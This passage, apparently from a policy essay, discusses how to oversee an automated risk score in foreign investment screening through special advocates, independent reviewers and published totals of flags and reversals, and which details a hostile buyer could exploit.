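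A security-cleared advocate can read the secret evidence that is withheld from the buyer. Britain introduced these special advocates in 1997 for immigration appeals that involved national security, and later extended their use to ordinary civil courts. They challenge the secret evidence on the person's behalf, but after reading it they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. Suppose a secret report says that a fund's chairman met a foreign intelligence officer on March 3. The chairman may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate generally can't ask him about it without permission.

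Advocates therefore work best when the affected party also receives a summary of the reasons. In *A. and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detained terrorism suspects had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Courts might well demand less for a company that has lost a purchase. An advocate dealing with a score would also need technical help and access to its inputs and test results, because the number alone would give a lawyer little basis for argument.

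Neither summaries nor advocates would catch a dangerous deal that the score missed, because the buyer has no reason to complain. Catching one requires an independent reviewer with full access, who can examine deals dropped from screening as well as those refused. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency did a similar review of how border officials chose air passengers for closer attention. It reported publicly that the border agency's records were too poor to verify whether all of these choices complied with the law. The review agency can expose a bad system but can't order it shut down, because its recommendations are not binding.

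An investment reviewer of this kind could read the case-level records, re-run the score and question the people who set the threshold. The reviewer could also tell the public, without describing the deal, whether a blamed analyst had a fair chance to catch the error. The main risk is that a reviewer who works closely with one small office for years may come to share its assumptions, which is a good reason to appoint reviewers for a fixed term.

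The easiest remedy is to publish totals of flags, overrides and reversals. A reversal here means a second reader disagrees with the first reviewer's decision. In the example below, reviewers drop most flags, and a second reader checks 40 randomly chosen dropped flags each year.

| Invented annual figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals flagged | 109 | 240 |
| Flags that reviewers dropped | 95 | 228 |
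| Dropped flags checked by a second reader | 40 | 40 |
| Reversals among those | 2 | 9 |

Flags more than doubled, and the share that reviewers dropped rose from 87% to 95%. The score may have gotten worse, or reviewers may have been rushing. The reversals suggest rushing, because they imply that reviewers wrongly dropped about 5 flags in the first year and about 51 in the second. These estimates are rough because they come from samples of 40, but they would give a legislator reason to ask about staffing without revealing anything about any company.

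### What an evader could use

Disclosing ownership cut-offs clearly helps hostile buyers. Disclosing data sources can help them too, since a buyer that learns reviewers rely on a particular commercial database can keep its own entry out of date.

The useful test for secrecy is whether a buyer could use the information to arrange a deal differently. Few buyers could do anything with last year's override total or the name of the official who approved the score. The public report already shows that CFIUS investigated only 90 of thousands of unfiled deals, which seems more helpful to evaders than either.

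| Information | Could a buyer use it to evade? | Who could safely have it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, weights and data sources | Yes | Independent reviewer, auditors, congressional committees |
| Types of deal that the score tends to miss | Yes, until the agency fixes the problem | The same |
| Facts behind an adverse decision | Sometimes | The buyer, in summary, and a cleared advocate |
| Purpose of the score and who approved it | Hardly | The public |
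| Yearly totals of flags, overrides and reversals | Hardly | The public |

Summaries carry more risk than totals because a hostile state can collect and compare them. It could, for example, have ten front companies submit slightly different bids. An agency can limit this risk by giving summaries only to buyers who face an adverse decision, and by describing the facts that worried it without saying how much each one counted.

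Totals can also reveal confidential information when the numbers are small. CFIUS requested only nine filings for unfiled deals in 2025, so a breakdown by country and industry might identify a single company. Publishing three-year totals without that breakdown would mostly solve the problem.

Someone outside the agency should also check what it chooses to keep secret. In Ibrahim's case, the government had both made the mistake and claimed secrecy, and a judge had to separate the secrecy claim from the mistake.
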